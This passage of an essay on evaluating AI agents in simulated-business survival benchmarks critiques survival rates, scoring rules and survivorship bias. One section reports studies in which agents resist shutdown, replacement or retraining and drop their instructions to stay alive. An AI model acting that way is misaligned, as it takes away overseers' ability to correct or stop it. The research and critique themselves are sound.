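| CEO Arena (September 2026) | 500 days | Cash drops below zero | 8 models and a fixed rule, 24 company outcomes each |

### How many runs survived

In EnterpriseArena, 16 percent of runs lasted all 132 months. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest models, survived four of its five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama-3-8B each survived one of five. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x7B survived none. Two finance professionals also played the simulation, and both survived. They may have had an advantage, because they could be the same two experts who checked the simulator's accounts. The stated years of experience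 are the same for both pairs.

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen survived four times out of five, and the 397-billion-parameter one survived one time out of five. Han and colleagues conclude from this that a larger model isn't necessarily a better finance chief. But if the two models had the same chance of surviving, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five.

The eleventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a reported survival rate of 50 percent, which isn't possible with five runs. Its average score and the spread around it are exactly what two runs would produce if one went bankrupt and the other ended at about $52 million.

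Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, later ran EnterpriseArena 50 times for each set-up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro survived only three of the 50 runs. This result isn't strictly comparable with the original paper's, because Lu and colleagues describe three scheduled crises that the original paper doesn't list. They mainly wanted to test a form of guidance in which they store recommended steps as a map, and the model making the decisions turns the relevant part of the map into advice before each one.

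| Model | Survived unaided | Survived with guidance | Average score unaided | Average score with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 58% | $78.9 million | $70.4 million |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 40% | $39.4 million | $39.6 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 34% | $31.9 million | $37.2 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | $28.6 million | $29.1 million |

With 50 runs in each condition, the difference in survival rates has a standard error of 7 to 10 points for the first three models. The 28-point gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore clear, but the 14-point gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast could be due to chance.

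In RetailBench, two of the seven models kept the supermarket open for all 180 days.

| Agent | Days survived | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 |
| Reference policy | 180 | 131,510 |

Both surviving models ended with less than their initial 30,000, so a longer test might have recorded them as failures too. The reference policy shows that the store can make a good profit, but it isn't a fair comparison because it is a hand-written program that reads each supplier's true quality and the real effect of each news item, which the models can only infer. Zhang and colleagues also tuned its settings on the simulator.

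Bankruptcy was less common in the other two tests. In E-Commerce Bench, 10 of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy: four by Qwen3.5-Plus and two each by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average final assets, at ¥1,431,425, followed by Claude Fable 5 at about ¥805,000. In CEO Arena, 16 of 216 companies went bankrupt.

### How long an agent survives by doing nothing

These survival rates are hard to compare across tests, partly because an idle business lasts much longer in some than in others. In RetailBench, a store that bought and sold nothing could pay its rent for 50 days and would reach its tenth day of negative funds around day 60. Zhang and colleagues state the ten-day rule for the reference policy. If it also applied to the models, the best runs of GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3 lasted no longer than an idle store, and those of MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B lasted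 less than two weeks longer.

EnterpriseArena has no idle agent as a formal control, but GPT-5.4 was nearly idle. It chose to pass in 99.1 percent of months and lasted 43 months on average. Llama-3.3-70B never asked for capital and lasted 38 months. Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x7B raised money but lasted only 50 months. The company's starting position therefore accounts for about 40 of those 50 months, so the average overstates how much the agents contributed.

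In E-Commerce Bench, by contrast, an agent that opened no shop would owe no shop charges and could skip through the year with its ¥100,000 intact. Three of the 18 models finished with less than ¥100,000 on average. Avoiding bankruptcy is therefore a weak achievement, and final assets are a much more informative measure.

Survival times are easier to interpret if the evaluator also runs an idle agent through every test and reports how much longer each model survived. In some additional runs, Yan and colleagues included an idle agent, whose company keeps trading on its initial settings, to check how each model affected the market as a whole.

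### How the businesses ran out of money

Many of the failures involve a delay between a decision and its effect on cash. In EnterpriseArena, an agent has to request capital months before needing it. At the start of one run, GPT-5.4 recognised that new loans would use up the company's cash before interest came in. It then ran a forecast on default assumptions that showed cash doubling within a year, and it dropped its earlier analysis. It passed for the next 26 months and used no tools in 15 of them. By month 27, cash had fallen from a peak of $40.3 million to $34.4 million, but the agent was still relying on the previous month's figure of $37.4 million.

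Lu and colleagues trace an unaided run of Grok 4.1 Fast through a similar failure. In month 31, the company had $14.2 million after losing about $7.4 million in a month, and the agent identified no risk of bankruptcy. A month later, with $6.2 million left, it requested $20 million. By month 33, the company had $683,000 in cash. The agent then tried to borrow as well, but the simulator rejected the request because the company could have only one request pending at a time. Another agent, which worked from a running summary of past events, mistakenly entered "18" when requesting $18 million.

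In E-Commerce Bench, agents pay for stock days before its sales bring in cash. In one example, a batch of 40 accessories costs ¥2,447 on the day of the order and brings in its first cash on day 16. Two runs of GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, so their bank balances must have been negative since day 8, before any customer's money had cleared.

Other agents had the money but hadn't transferred it. Across all 90 runs, the bank balance was negative on 177 days, and on 66 of those days the agent had enough in its sales platform account to cover the shortfall. No tool showed how many days in a row the balance had been negative. The failure rule applies only to the bank account, so a profitable business can go bankrupt because its agent didn't make a transfer. This is a real operating error, but it reveals little about how well the agent understands the market, so whether it should count as a failure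 depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Failures in RetailBench develop more slowly. The models chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6 percent of their orders and the best one for 21.5 percent, but poor goods later led to returns and bad reviews. They also repriced or restocked fewer than eight products a day on average, although the best models were selling more than 30.

### Long runs and unpredictable ones

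All four environments change during a run, but most of the change is the same every time. E-Commerce Bench is the clearest case. A formula calculates how many units customers buy from the price, the season, the shop's reputation and a calendar of ten market events and eight promotions. Fixed rules determine which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts their decisions into words. Any remaining randomness comes from a seed shared by all runs. Two agents that took the same actions would therefore end the year with the same amount of money, though wording and advertised delivery times could differ slightly.

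The agent doesn't know the calendar of events, so a storm or a sale can surprise it, but all five runs of each model cover the same year. Qwen3.7-Max finished one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790, and nearly all of that difference must come from its own choices. The test is therefore good for comparing models under identical conditions, but it is weak evidence of how they would do in a different year.

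The test also offers some evidence on whether agents adapt within a run. Fan and colleagues examined repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, where an agent could start negotiating from the best price it had already obtained. They compared the sequence of prices each agent paid with the same prices in random order. Sixteen of the 18 models did worse than the random order, which means they tended to lose discounts they had already won. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the team that built the benchmark, did best.

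RetailBench also uses one configuration with one seed. The agent receives 20 news items a day, of which about two affect demand or supply.

EnterpriseArena has more randomness. Its economy replays monthly data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates disguised so that the model can't just remember what happened. A model might still recognise the period from the jump in unemployment in spring 2020. The company's margins, customer growth and loan collections vary at random each month, as do the results of requests for capital. All of this randomness follows distributions that Han and colleagues chose, so it is what Knight called risk.

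They attribute most failures, which occur between months 40 and 60, to a turn from good to bad economic conditions. Those months correspond to spring 2018 through around the start of 2020, before the pandemic appears in the data. Near-idle agents also fail at around month 40, which suggests that the company may need new capital by then whatever the economy does. The Grok run also supports this explanation, because its cash was already falling fast before the first scheduled crisis in month 32. Running the same agents with a constant economy would show how many failures the downturn causes and how many come from a long horizon with slow funding.

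Only CEO Arena makes other adapting agents a main source of change. To measure their effect, Yan and colleagues replay the same market with a fixed rule in place of one model and let the other seven companies respond. The company ended $116,000 better off on average with GPT-6 Astra than with the rule, and its rivals ended $350,000 better off in total. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the company ended $132,000 better off, but its rivals ended $221,000 worse off. A company's survival in this test therefore depends partly on its rivals.

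These effects are hard to measure reliably. Of the 56 pairings of a model with a rival it might affect, only four had an average effect larger than its standard deviation across five comparisons. The fixed rule's performance also limits what the test can show about adaptation. The rule never went bankrupt in 24 outcomes, and its average score was higher than those of five of the eight models. Staying solvent in this changing market evidently didn't require the kind of learning that a language model might offer.

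VibeLifeBench changes its world without notice but scores the agent on fixed checks, so its result is a fixed-objective score. The business tests mostly measure survival instead, in an environment that repeats.

OpenLife (June 2026) moved the test out of the simulator. Six agents had to earn their running budget in the open world, where events can surprise the evaluator as well. However, people repaired faults and added tools during the run. If an agent would have stopped after three weeks without a repair, that is its survival time without help, even if it was still running months later. An evaluator who logs every intervention can report survival time both with and without help.

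### How reporting rules change the findings

For each model, RetailBench reports the longest run from up to three ways of organising the agent's work, such as having it plan before acting. If a model had a one in three chance of lasting 180 days on each attempt, the best of three attempts would last that long about 70 percent of the time. The published result would usually be 180 days, even though most of the model's attempts would end sooner. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with only one of the three methods, so it had fewer chances to produce a good run than models tested with all three.

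EnterpriseArena's original score is zero for any run in which the company goes bankrupt. For other runs, it is five times the last year's revenue, plus cash, minus $5,000 for each tool use. Lu and colleagues instead calculate this value every month and average it over the run. A company worth $30 million for 33 months that goes bankrupt in the next would therefore score zero on the original measure but about $30 million on theirs.

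| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Value at the end | $0 |
| Monthly average up to bankruptcy | $29.1 million |
| Monthly average over all 132 months, with zeros after bankruptcy | $7.5 million |

This explains how Gemini 3.5 Flash could go bankrupt in all 50 unaided runs and still have an average score of $28.6 million. It also means that an agent can survive more often but score lower on average, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it was given guidance.

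The overall survival rate depends on what is averaged. Han and colleagues report that 16 percent of model runs survived. The bottom row of their results shows 26 percent, which is the average of the rates for the eleven models and the human players. Without the humans, that average is 19 percent.

In E-Commerce Bench, the best model's average final assets are 1,264 times the worst model's. The ratio is so large because the worst model, Qwen3.5-Plus, went bankrupt four times in five and averaged only about ¥1,130. Another ¥1,130 on its average, a trivial sum in this test, would have halved the ratio. The next-worst model, Qwen3.6-Plus, never went bankrupt and averaged about ¥47,000. The best model's average was 30 times that.

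Average assets also don't show how risky a model is. GPT-5.5 came third in that test with an average of about ¥702,000, but two of its five runs went bankrupt. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged ¥498,000 with no bankruptcies, so an owner with only one business might well prefer it. Fan and colleagues list bankruptcies next to average assets, which lets readers weigh one against the other.

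CEO Arena also reports the two results separately. Its score is final cash plus the resale value of unsold stock, minus the company's initial value.

| Agent | Average score | Bankruptcies in 24 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 |
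| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 |

Five agents had the same number of bankruptcies, but their average scores ranged from a gain of $117,000 to a loss of $120,000. Of the 216 companies, 200 survived but 145 ended with a negative score, so at least 129 of the survivors lost money. The 93 percent survival rate alone would give a misleading picture of this market.

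The 24 outcomes for each agent provide less evidence than 24 independent runs would, because they come from three seeds, with eight markets per seed that differ in only one or two companies. When Yan and colleagues reran all the markets for one seed twice, the average ranking stayed the same, but some agents swapped places in individual runs and Qwen 3.8 Max's average changed sign.

### Newer models and better guidance

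EnterpriseArena's 16 percent figure comes from models available in March 2026. Neither the original experiment nor the later one with 50 runs included GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had no bankruptcies in five runs of E-Commerce Bench or in 24 outcomes in CEO Arena, and GPT-6 Astra had none in CEO Arena. These tests are too different from EnterpriseArena to predict how the two models would do there, but they show that some language-model agents can keep a simulated business solvent for a year.

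A survival rate can also change greatly while the model stays the same. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues let Gemini 3.5 Flash develop its own guidance for EnterpriseArena over ten rounds. In each round, the agent played 20 practice runs, and the model compared good runs with bad ones and edited the map of recommended steps. It kept an edit only if results on 20 other runs didn't get worse. The final map no longer included the option of passing. Its recommended steps were to read the agent's notes, check its cash, make a forecast, save the result and look at the market before deciding whether to raise capital.

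The agent survived 17 of 20 new test runs with this map and none of 20 without it. An intermediate version survived 19 of 20, but Lu and colleagues report the final version's result because picking the best version by its test results would have exaggerated the gain.

The improvement shows that the model could already carry out every step it needed but lacked a reliable routine. Whether the agent can handle an unfamiliar crisis is still unknown, because the practice and test runs used different random seeds but had crises in the same months with the same effects. The edits Lu and colleagues describe concern the order of steps and contain no dates, so the routine might also work in other conditions. To find out, an evaluator could freeze the map, move the crises to other months, add a new kind of crisis and count the survivors again.

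## What survival leaves out and how to report both

An agent can survive a test and achieve almost nothing in it. In RetailBench, both supermarkets that lasted the full 180 days ended with less money than they started with. An agent can also survive by relying on a quirk of the simulator or by making others bear its losses. Evaluators therefore need to report both survival and performance, and someone has to decide how to weigh them.

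### Surviving without doing the job

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vending-machine test that lasts a simulated year. A run ends early if the business has lost $500, or if the agent goes 20 days without a successful order. The second rule ends runs in which the agent still has money but has stopped trading. In the version with phishing, refunds and machine faults, Hy3 Preview earned $1,555 on average, but four of its five runs ended under this rule. GPT-5.4 earned only $338 on average but completed all five. Hy3 Preview's survival rate is therefore 100 percent if failure means bankruptcy and 20 percent if it means not finishing the year.

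Such a rule catches only complete inactivity. In the version without incidents, a script that restocked the machine by a fixed routine finished the year with an average loss of $257. *MerchantBench* (2026), a test of online shopkeeping, also reports how many listings stayed active and how many tool calls the agent made. These figures work best as a check, because an agent rewarded for tool calls could make pointless ones.

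A busy agent may survive for a reason its developers didn't intend. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulates a bacterium-like body in a dish with moving food. A small controller moves the body until the controller's clock runs out, and then a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller replaces it. The clock runs twenty times more slowly near the food, so controllers that keep the body there last longer and leave more copies, which is the only reward they receive.

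In the first version of this world, a separate guidance force already brought the body close to the food. Selection improved on this by adding a nearly constant backward push. The push kept the body moving too slowly for its heading to update, so it always acted in the same direction across the dish. Together, the push and the guidance force held the body just inside the feeding area.

A constant push that used no sensor, position or clock produced the same improvement that Shkolnikov had first interpreted as steering, so the controllers didn't need to sense anything to achieve it. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors performed better, so selection had produced a strategy that was easy to reach rather than the best one.

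In the second world, Shkolnikov made the guidance out of date, so the old trick no longer worked reliably. The best constant push kept the body near the food 40.5 percent of the time, while the selected populations did so 68.4, 74.0 and 85.6 percent of the time in three runs. Their performance dropped sharply without the food sensor, so this time they were using it. In the third world, the sensor's left and right switched places halfway through. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1 percent, while those that kept mutating recovered to more than 40.5 percent in all three runs. Each run contained 2,048 lineages, but they shared a world and a stream of random numbers, so each condition has only three independent results.

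An evaluator can't tell from a survival record in the first world whether the agent is steering or using the blind push. To find out, the evaluator can run a control that lacks the ability being tested, remove the agent's sensors, or change the condition that the blind push depends on. If the user only wants the body near the food, the blind push is harmless until conditions change.

### Costs that fall on somebody else

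A coffee trader with $2,500 in the bank and $3,000 in overdue supplier invoices is viable under a rule based only on cash, even though it is surviving at its suppliers' expense. Subtracting overdue invoices from the balance fixes this case, but other costs never appear in the agent's accounts.

CEO Arena measures one such harm, to rivals, who lost more than GPT-5.6 Sol's company gained. Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol won customers by spending more on marketing and capacity, and that its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting back. Compared with the fixed rule, the eight companies together did worse under two of the three random seeds and better under the third.

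Losing customers to a better competitor isn't necessarily a harm that an evaluator should penalise, because the customers may have gained. CEO Arena's scores exclude customers' welfare. Fines and mishandled orders are clearer signs of trouble, and *MerchantBench* reports both alongside the shop's net assets.

### When survival becomes the goal

Measuring how long an agent lasts influences its behaviour only when developers train on the measurement, put it in the prompt, or keep the agents that score best. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for one measurable activity can draw effort away from other valuable ones, a result that *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies to AI agents. If developers keep the five longest-running of fifty agents, they select for anything that prolongs a run, including ignoring a request to stop.

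*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) looked for a related effect on ethics. Three agents played a text adventure in which they had to survive increasing danger. Two were Bayesian agents, one optimised by an evolutionary method and the other by a statistical one, and the third was GPT-4o. According to the abstract of the first version, the agents turned to unethical behaviour as danger rose, but the final version says only that their ethical behaviour became unpredictable.

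The reported correlations don't show ethical scores falling as danger rises. The correlation between danger and ethical score was 0.07 for the evolved agent, 0.03 for the statistical one and 0.12 for GPT-4o. Only the last is statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.049). It suggests that GPT-4o made more ethical choices when in more danger, but danger accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in its score. Cruel choices were correlated with lower survival for two of the agents. For the statistical agent, exploitation and apathy were correlated with slightly higher survival, but these are two of 21 such correlations, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance.

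The game also gives weak support to the wider claim that designing agents to prioritise survival makes unethical behaviour more likely. All three agents played to survive, so there is no comparison group without that aim. GPT-4o played the game and also wrote its scenarios and ethical labels, so it may have had an advantage because the game reflected its own idea of a good choice. Honesty may help a character survive in such a story because stories often reward it. A better test would give the same scenarios to agents with and without a survival goal, use fixed rules for the outcomes, and have people judge the choices.

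Agents can put survival first even when nobody asks them to. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge or turned back, while Gemini and Claude agents kept going. The agents that turned back would score better on a survival count, although they didn't follow their instructions.

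In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in situations where the person they worked for needed them to be shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse this in 26.4 percent of episodes. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) also reports risky behaviour in models under survival pressure. Such behaviour can lengthen an agent's survival time, so an evaluator who ranks agents by survival should test for it separately.

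An agent that argues against being replaced may be biased towards keeping itself, or it may really be the better system. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test that separates these explanations. A model compares two systems using the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. If it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second, the figures can't be the reason. This bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 percent better.

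### A population that gave up a harmful habit

Survival pressure can also remove bad behaviour. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures that eat, reproduce and collect coins. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy, but the creatures' initial reward function gives a reward of 0.3 for each one. Without learning, populations survived a steady supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but all died out at 50 or more.

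In the main experiment, the supply rose from 10 to well over 50. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, whether or not their bodies evolved and whether or not they kept learning. Learning helped them last about 50 percent longer, but the reward they learned from was still for collecting coins. A creature could have received more reward by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but none of the populations discovered this in time.

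Other populations used RULE, in which mothers pass on modified rewards. Each mother compares what she has earned from each source with what she expected to earn by her age. If she has earned more from coins than expected, her offspring's reward for coins goes up by a small step, and if she has earned less, it goes down. This can raise the coin reward within a family, but creatures that spend their time collecting coins have fewer offspring. In the surviving populations, the average coin reward fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. Without bodily evolution, 18 of the 22 populations using RULE survived.

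The method had limits. When bodies evolved as well, nine of twelve populations survived the slower rise in coins and none of twelve survived the faster one. In another experiment, with poisonous coins, nine of twelve populations survived a weak poison that increased slowly, and none of twelve survived a strong one that increased quickly. Bailey attributes this second difference to speed, but the strength of the poison differed too.

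RULE worked because the creatures that collected coins had fewer descendants, so selection could act against the habit. The coffee trader's unpaid suppliers lose money, but their losses don't shorten the trader's run. Survival pressure will not make it pay them unless they can cut off its deliveries or take it to court. Before relying on survival to correct a behaviour, an evaluator should therefore check whether the behaviour makes the agent itself less likely to survive or reproduce.

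### Whose survival to measure

Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to order medicines and replaces it with a newer version twice in a year. No version lasts more than five months, but the ordering service runs every day. Patients still go nine days without one medicine because no version orders it in time. Survival looks poor when measured for each version and perfect when measured for the service, but neither measure shows the shortage, which is what matters to the patients.

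The evaluator of a deployed agent should normally start with the people who depend on it, because the service exists for them. The service's record shows whether help was available, and the agent's record shows how often the operator has to repair or replace it. In Bailey's experiment, too, the population and its members fared differently. Some populations survived the slower rise in coins by evolving smaller bodies and shorter lives. In one example, the average maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds.

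A planned shutdown shouldn't count as a failure, because counting it would give a better score to an agent that resists shutdown. The evaluator can treat the run as censored if the shutdown had nothing to do with the agent's condition. But operators often shut down an agent because they expect it to fail, so the report should list such shutdowns separately, with the reason for each.

### One set of results and three rankings

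Here are results for three imaginary agents that each ran 20 times. A failed run scores 0.

| Agent | Runs survived | Score in each surviving run | Mean over all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 (40%) | 100 | 40 |
| Q | 18 (90%) | 40 | 36 |
| R | 20 (100%) | 5 | 5 |

From best to worst, the agents rank R, Q, P by survival rate and P, Q, R by mean score over all runs. Under a third rule, which selects the agent with the best mean among those with a survival rate of at least 80 percent, the choice is Q.

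Published tests use similar rules. In RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues published each model's longest-surviving run and used net worth only to break ties. That rule would pick R from these agents. EnterpriseArena scores a bankrupt run as zero, so averaging its scores over all runs would favour P.

P's lead over Q in mean score is also unreliable. P's scores are all either 0 or 100, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points. Q's lead in survival, 18 runs against 8, is much clearer.

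### Why the survivors' average misleads

Averaging only the surviving runs gives 100 for P, 40 for Q and 5 for R. This makes P look two and a half times as good as Q because it leaves out P's 12 failures. If P took bigger risks and survived only four runs, scoring 150 in each, its average over surviving runs would rise from 100 to 150, but its average over all runs would fall from 40 to 30.

The average can even rise when nothing has improved. Suppose ten businesses are worth $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000, and a crash ruins the five smallest without affecting the others. The average value of the surviving businesses rises from $55,000 to $80,000.

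This error, called survivorship bias, has a long history in finance. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites research showing that leaving out closed mutual funds inflated average returns by 1 to 2 percent a year. An error of 1.4 percent a year makes an investment look about a third more valuable after 20 years.

Reporting only the best run has a similar effect. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), another business simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol turned $1 million into $11.31 million in its best run, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those two count as zero, the average of the three runs is $3.77 million.

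Runs can also drop out of an average because they never produced a score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 19.3 percent of runs across four tasks ran out of budget before finishing. If the completed runs averaged 60 points, counting the others as zero would lower the mean to about 48. The average for surviving runs is still useful for showing what an agent achieves when it doesn't fail, if it appears next to the survival rate.

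### Choosing the required survival rate

Scoring a failed run as 0 assumes that failure does no harm beyond the lost output. If we also subtract L points for each failure, the averages become 40 − 0.6L for P, 36 − 0.1L for Q and 5 for R.

| Extra cost of a failure | Best agent |
|---|---|
| Below 8 | P |
| 8 to 310 | Q |
| Above 310 | R |

An owner who can put a price on failure therefore doesn't need a required rate. Q is the best choice if a failure costs between 0.2 and nearly 8 times what Q earns in a successful run.

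If no price seems right, the user's needs should determine the required survival rate. Suppose a company runs ten branches, each with its own agent, and wants to be 95 percent sure that at least eight will still be open after a year. If the branches fail independently, each agent needs a survival rate of about 91 percent. At 80 percent, the company would have only a 68 percent chance of keeping at least eight open. If a single shock could close them all, even 91 percent would not be enough.

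The survival rate also has to match the length of the deployment. If the risk is constant, an agent with a 90 percent chance of surviving one year has only a 59 percent chance of surviving five. To have an 80 percent chance of lasting five years, it needs a yearly survival rate of about 95.6 percent.

Q survived 18 of 20 runs, but its true survival rate could still be below 80 percent. An agent with a true rate of exactly 80 percent would survive 18 or more of 20 runs about one time in five. To show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is above 80 percent, an agent would have to survive all 20. An evaluator who required that confidence would have to choose R simply because the test was small.

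With 100 runs, surviving 87 is enough, and an agent whose true survival rate is 90 percent has about an 88 percent chance of surviving at least that many. The evaluator should therefore choose the required rate, the confidence level and the number of runs together, before seeing any results. It also helps to show how the selection changes with the required rate. In this example, the simple rule selects P for required rates up to 40 percent, Q for rates above 40 and up to 90 percent, and R for rates above 90 percent.

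### What a complete report contains

Here is a possible summary of the three agents over a year, with an idle agent for comparison. The last four rows use additional invented figures.

| | P | Q | R | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs survived | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 95% interval for the survival rate | 19–64% | 68–99% | 83–100% | 83–100% |
| Mean over all runs (standard error) | 40 (11) | 36 (3) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
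| Mean over surviving runs | 100 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Median survival time | 210 days | over 365 days | over 365 days | over 365 days |
| Average largest fall from a peak | 70 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Days with a completed trade | 61% | 83% | 3% | 0% |
| Unpaid bills at the end | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R survived every run, but the last column shows that a do-nothing agent also survived every run and scored just as well.

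*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, reports several of these measures together. In one mode, a merchant starts with $100 and pays $8 per period plus $1 per round of bargaining, for up to 50 periods. The results table lists final cash with its standard error, the survival rate, the median time of ruin and the largest fall from a peak. The median covers only the sessions that ended in ruin, so a model that fails in one of four sessions, in period 10, looks worse than a model that fails in all four, in period 30. A median over all sessions, like the one in the table above, avoids this. With four sessions per model, all these figures are also very uncertain.

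A final figure and a survival rate may not show how performance changed during the year. In the version of Cheng and colleagues' vending test without incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended with an average profit of $495, but its profit averaged over the whole year was −$10 because it recovered late. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had similar year-average profits of $1,237 and $1,192. But Kimi K2.6's earnings fell from $5.89 a day in the first three months to $2.86 in the last three, while GPT-5.4's rose from $5.69 to $7.67. An owner planning a second year would want to know these trends. When a test includes several shocks, reporting how many runs reached each one also helps, as Lu and colleagues do for the three crises in EnterpriseArena.

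In the text around the table, evaluators should define failure, say whose survival the figures describe, and list every way a run could end. They should give the horizon, the number of independent runs, and any repairs or advice the agent received. They should also describe the shocks, say whether the agent had notice of them, and state which rules they fixed in advance.

The evaluator should also publish every run's result, including failures. Fan and colleagues keep bankrupt runs in their averages and report a standard deviation with each mean, which helps, but a reader can't reconstruct five separate outcomes from two numbers. An owner who loses 500 points from each failure can use the separate outcomes to work out that R is the best of the three agents, even if the evaluator recommended Q.
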